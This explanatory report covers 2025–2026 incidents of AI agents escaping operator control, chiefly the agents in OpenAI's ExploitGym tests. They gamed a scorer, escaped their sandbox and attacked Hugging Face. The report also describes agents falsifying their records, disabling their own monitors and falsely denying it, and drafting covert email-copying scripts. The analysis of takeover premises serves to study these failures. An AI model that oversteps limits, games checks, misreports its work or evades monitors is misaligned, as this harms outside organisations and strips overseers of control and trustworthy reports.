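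Apollo Research tested whether Astra would deceive or sabotage its users. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it could do. Because Astra so often showed awareness of being tested, and testing lasted only three days, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

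Researchers can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying real work, as OpenAI did. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real record from a pair, Sol chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a perfect imitation. A model's statement that its surroundings are fake is not a reliable safeguard. In AISI's exercises, Astra often considered, correctly, that the targets might be simulated. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had written the same about parts of their environment that were real, and then acted outside their limits.

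## AI agents outside their operators' control in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, AI agents got past their restrictions and into the computers of organisations that were not part of any test. The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI published a technical report on it, Hugging Face published its own account, and outside researchers examined the agents' records.

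### The test

OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises, to measure how well its models could attack software. In each exercise, an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI turned off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks so that it could see the models' full ability, and relied on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet.

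The set includes 198 exercises, 22% of the total, that no model has ever solved. Some of these are probably impossible. Agents that could not solve their exercise looked for other ways to pass it. Of the exercises that agents discussed with each other, 93% were among these 198. The agents reached the internet by exploiting faults in an internal service that supplied them with software.

### Warnings before the attack

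In May, agents in training had begun leaving notes for each other in that service, when one asked whether any other had a file it needed. By 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access around that time.

On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

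The agents then used the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day, found that somebody had gained administrator access to it, and took it offline. They rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they had found. They let the security tests resume on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again just after midnight that night.

OpenAI acknowledges that the managers responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' messages or realise what they meant. Staff in FirstEnergy's control room were similarly uninformed before the 2003 blackout.

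### The attack and Hugging Face's response

On 11 July the agents began breaking into Hugging Face's internal systems, using faults in its software as well as passwords and keys that its users had left exposed online. They had administrator access to several groups of servers within 13 hours of first running a command on one of the company's machines. They also copied four private collections of code.

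Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a language model that the company uses to sort security alerts flagged the agents' break-in. Staff then used their own AI agents to review more than 17,000 recorded actions, which took hours instead of days. They had first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran an openly available model on its own computers.

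Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had carried it out but not whose they were. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

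### How OpenAI found and stopped its agents

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's security tool raised another alert, this time because agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Between the alert and 17:37, when staff began stopping the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, took control of a server and created an administrator account.

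On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI had blocked all new ExploitGym runs by the end of that day. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down everything that used the family of research models behind the attack, but on 29 July they found one more version still in use and shut it down.

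| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First alert, 27 June | Staff begin stopping the tests, 19 July | 22 days |
| Agents back on the internet, 8 July | OpenAI's next alert about them, 19 July | 11½ days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | OpenAI connects it with its own agents, 20 July | 4 days |
| Alert at 12:03, 19 July | Staff begin stopping the tests, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| The same alert | Staff shut down the last version found, 29 July | 10 days |

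Hugging Face ended the attack six days before OpenAI, the agents' operator, noticed it. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, its staff had received an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the agents continue.

### What the agents were trying to do

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' actions and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used a message board they had improvised and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release.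 The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Reading them at ten seconds each would take one person about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise without solving it. But a paper about ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag, and they spent days looking for a way to fool this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never included the check in its version of the test. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI, in its report, puts more weight on a search for the solutions.

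One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own scores so that the others could learn from the results. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group.

Agents also falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, all apparently in small trials. Their reasoning was about deceiving the automatic scorer, and METR found no case in which they meant to deceive people. But investigators use the same records, so more thorough falsification could have misled them too.

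OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to make a post on a website show a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took control of the whole computer, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. This is Wiener's problem with objectives, because OpenAI wanted agents that could do the work but rewarded results they could also get by cheating.

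### Limits of the investigation

METR could not question the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the attack. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July and so excluded the agents' later break-in at OpenAI. The researchers did not examine how training produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

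There was far too much material for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. The general course of events is still fairly certain, because the victim, the operator and METR reconstructed it from partly separate records. Why the agents acted as they did is less certain.

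METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free computing. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. The researchers also admit they considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stand by their conclusions.

### Later discoveries at OpenAI

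After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began searching its records for other cases in which agents had done something on outside systems that nobody had asked for. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that the records total around 50 petabytes and that the review will take months. Some of the incidents OpenAI has found happened before the attack.

On 18 June an agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines got into an Australian Medicare portal without permission and opened both public and private files. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the Australian authorities said the agent had not seen anyone's personal data. OpenAI discovered the incident 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government after another 30 days.

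Agents also misbehaved on American government websites. At the Department of Education they found developers' access keys but collected only public information, according to The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов*. Others republished public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission without being told to. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, October 2026) describes cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them.

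Counts of known incidents vary partly by source. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November and described the attack on Hugging Face as one of at least 80 incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has yet tested his claims. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

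### Two pauses in training

OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the first pause, which lasted two weeks and applied to models that OpenAI intended to release. The company used the time to strengthen its sandboxes and extend its monitoring. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

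The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in training, trying to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues, got past the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mediafax reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this after about 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after the contact. OpenAI had cut the time it took to notice an escape from days to minutes, but its staff far exceeded the half hour they were supposed to have for ruling out a false alarm.

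OpenAI also found that its monitoring had underrated some earlier cases. When an agent reached the outside world but failed to get the information it was searching for, the monitoring sometimes treated the failure as a sign that the agent had not reached the outside world at all.

Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they escaped from sandboxes and reached the internet. The company fixed the faults they had used. It said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

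*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood had meanwhile found further weaknesses during a pilot review. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

### Agents that switched off their monitors

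Two incidents in October happened during ordinary programming work inside OpenAI. On 3 October a programmer's agent, which had been told not to send messages on the company's chat application, was fixing a testing system. It switched off the alerts that the system sent to the security team. Three days later another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had no "satisfying explanation" yet.

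The first agent may have taken its instruction too literally, since a security alert is a kind of message. The second is harder to excuse because of its false denial, although a language model can also misdescribe its work by mistake. OpenAI had seen several other cases in which agents started software with its monitoring turned off. Carelessness would be a less likely explanation if agents copying a program dropped its monitors much more often than unrelated components.

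On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent whose working memory had been reset had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to the Hindustan Times. The agent never ran the scripts, and OpenAI caught the problem before any harm occurred. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from a safety measure, training the model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

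OpenAI has since agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards from within. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will look into whether models could work secretly against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

### Incidents at other companies

Between July and September Anthropic disclosed four incidents, all from security tests that it had connected to the internet by mistake. The Hindustan Times summarises them:

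- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into another organisation's system and read a user's personal information, after trying unsuccessfully to abort.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and then backed off.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which real computers installed.

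Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models could reach the internet without breaking out of anything. Claude Opus 4.7 had instructions to attack a business and picked the wrong one. The attack did real harm, largely because Anthropic had made an error in setting up the tests.

In August, the UK's AI Security Institute found that models had tried to get results by manipulating people. It recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These totals do not show which model is more prone to manipulation, because they also depend on how many opportunities each model had.

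In an earlier case from China, researchers working on Alibaba's ROME, a model designed to run agents, reported in December 2025 that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency and open a connection to an outside computer during training, though nobody had asked it to do either. The company's firewall detected the activity, and the researchers at first suspected an ordinary intruder or a configuration error. This is one of the few cases that resemble Omohundro's prediction about acquiring resources, because cryptocurrency would give an agent money. But the researchers did not show that ROME had any plan for spending it.

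In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer there without asking the engineer first, which was its only unauthorised action. The colleague followed the advice, and for about two hours employees had access to company and user data they should not have been able to see.

### When users cannot stop an agent

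Individual users have also lost control of agents. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described how an agent began deleting her email. She had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, but her inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost this instruction. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the computer it was on and ended the program.

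Her messages reached the agent through the same conversation that had already lost one of her instructions. The switch that worked was outside that conversation, as engineers require for an emergency stop. An email service could protect such users more simply by keeping deleted messages for 30 days and preventing the agent from erasing them sooner.

In late 2025 a user of Google's programming tool Antigravity asked it to clear temporary files from a project, and it deleted the contents of an entire drive. In July 2025 another coding system wiped a company's database and wrongly told the user that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and succeeded. Both systems did the damage before anyone could have objected, so a stop button would have been useless. A backup, or a rule that the agent must ask before deleting anything, would have helped.

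### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory to track such cases. The observatory collects them from social media, where people post descriptions, screenshots and transcripts of what their agents have done. This method can reveal problems that no company has announced, and is much faster than an official investigation.

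In the 30 days to 7 August 2026, the Observatory counted an average of 11.3 incidents a day, or about 340 in total. This was about 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. Most of these incidents were probably far smaller than the attack on Hugging Face.

The count could rise without agents becoming any less reliable. If one agent task in 100,000 leads to a post about misbehaviour, the Observatory will find ten incidents a day when people run a million tasks a day and 11 when they run 1.1 million. The 30 days, which began on 9 July, included both Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's admission five days later, and the publicity probably made users more alert to odd behaviour and keener to post about it. Some posts may also be exaggerated or invented.

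Other errors make the count too low. A company that finds an agent in its private systems has little reason to announce it on social media, and a user may never notice that an agent has exceeded its authority. To tell whether the rate of misbehaviour is rising, researchers would need to know how many tasks agents perform and check a random sample of them. The Observatory's figures are more useful as a source of cases to investigate.

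### Do the incidents show a real loss of control?

Stuart Russell said at a conference in November that "we are already seeing significant loss of control events happening," according to the Hindustan Times. He pointed out that OpenAI's agents had taken over much of the company's own computing equipment and attacked Hugging Face, and he warned that something similar could happen in financial markets.

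The main argument against treating the incidents as a warning about AI in general is that they happened under special conditions. OpenAI had turned off safeguards, given agents impossible exercises and allowed them to work for an unusually long time. In its report, OpenAI calls the attack an outlier caused by a rare combination of these circumstances. In later experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products reduced agents' tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100.

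That is a large improvement, but when agents share what they find, a few exceptions can matter as well as the average tendency. Suppose 1,000 agents in a group of 20,000 would try to get out, and better instructions reduce this to ten. If one of the ten succeeds and tells the rest how, more may follow. The same instructions should also make the others less willing to join, so the danger would fall, though perhaps not by a factor of 100.

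The incidents also did not all happen under special conditions. The agents that interfered with their monitors in October were doing ordinary programming work. And developers test their most capable models before adding all the safeguards, so a dangerous model is most likely to surprise them during testing.

A second objection is that the agents sought only a better score, not power for its own sake. They focused less on Hugging Face once it seemed to hold nothing useful about the scoring, which is good evidence against a desire to dominate. But the takeover argument does not require such a desire, and it also applies to Omohundro's chess robot, which aims only to improve its score.

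Whether OpenAI lost control depends on the definition. The 2025 International AI Safety Report counts an incident as loss of control only if there is no clear path to regaining it. This incident does not qualify, because OpenAI's staff could stop the agents and did so within hours of deciding to. But for 11 days the agents did things that OpenAI had not authorised and did not know about, so OpenAI was not directing them. In the ordinary sense of the term it had lost control, and Russell is right about that. The incident was not a takeover, because the agents could not keep what they had gained.

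### Which route, and which premises?

Most of the incidents combine a wrong objective with somebody's mistake. In the attack on Hugging Face, both companies lost control, but for different reasons. OpenAI's agents pursued a score against its wishes, and outsiders captured Hugging Face's machines. Hugging Face responded with the ordinary methods of dealing with an intruder.

| Incident | Main route | How people discovered it |
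|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, for OpenAI | Objective | Alerts and an exchange with the victim |
| Hugging Face, for Hugging Face | Capture | AI that sorts security alerts |
| Australian Medicare portal | Objective | Review of old records, 54 days later |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Fault in setting up the tests | The company's disclosures do not all describe the same kind of error by the model |
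| ROME | Objective | Firewall |
| Deleted email | Fault: the agent lost an instruction | The user saw it happen |
| OpenAI's disabled monitors | Uncertain | OpenAI's internal reporting |

These cases strongly support the first two premises of the takeover argument, that operators delegate authority and then cannot work out in time what the machine is doing. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and investigators later needed AI to read the records. The incidents also support the third premise, because the agents' objective was a score, whereas OpenAI wanted an honest measurement.

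The evidence for the fourth premise, that a system has reason to avoid interruption, is mixed. Agents bypassed restrictions and tampered with records to get a passing score, but OpenAI's report doesn't describe any agents trying to stop staff from ending their runs. An agent that removes its monitor while copying code may become harder to interrupt, but nobody has shown that any agent removed its monitor for that purpose.

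On the fifth premise, the agents showed that they could break into well-defended systems and remain unnoticed for days. They did much worse against people trying to remove them, since Hugging Face shut them out within about two and a half days. However, according to OpenAI's report, stopping these agents did not remove the keys and code they had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found these and used them to regain administrator access.
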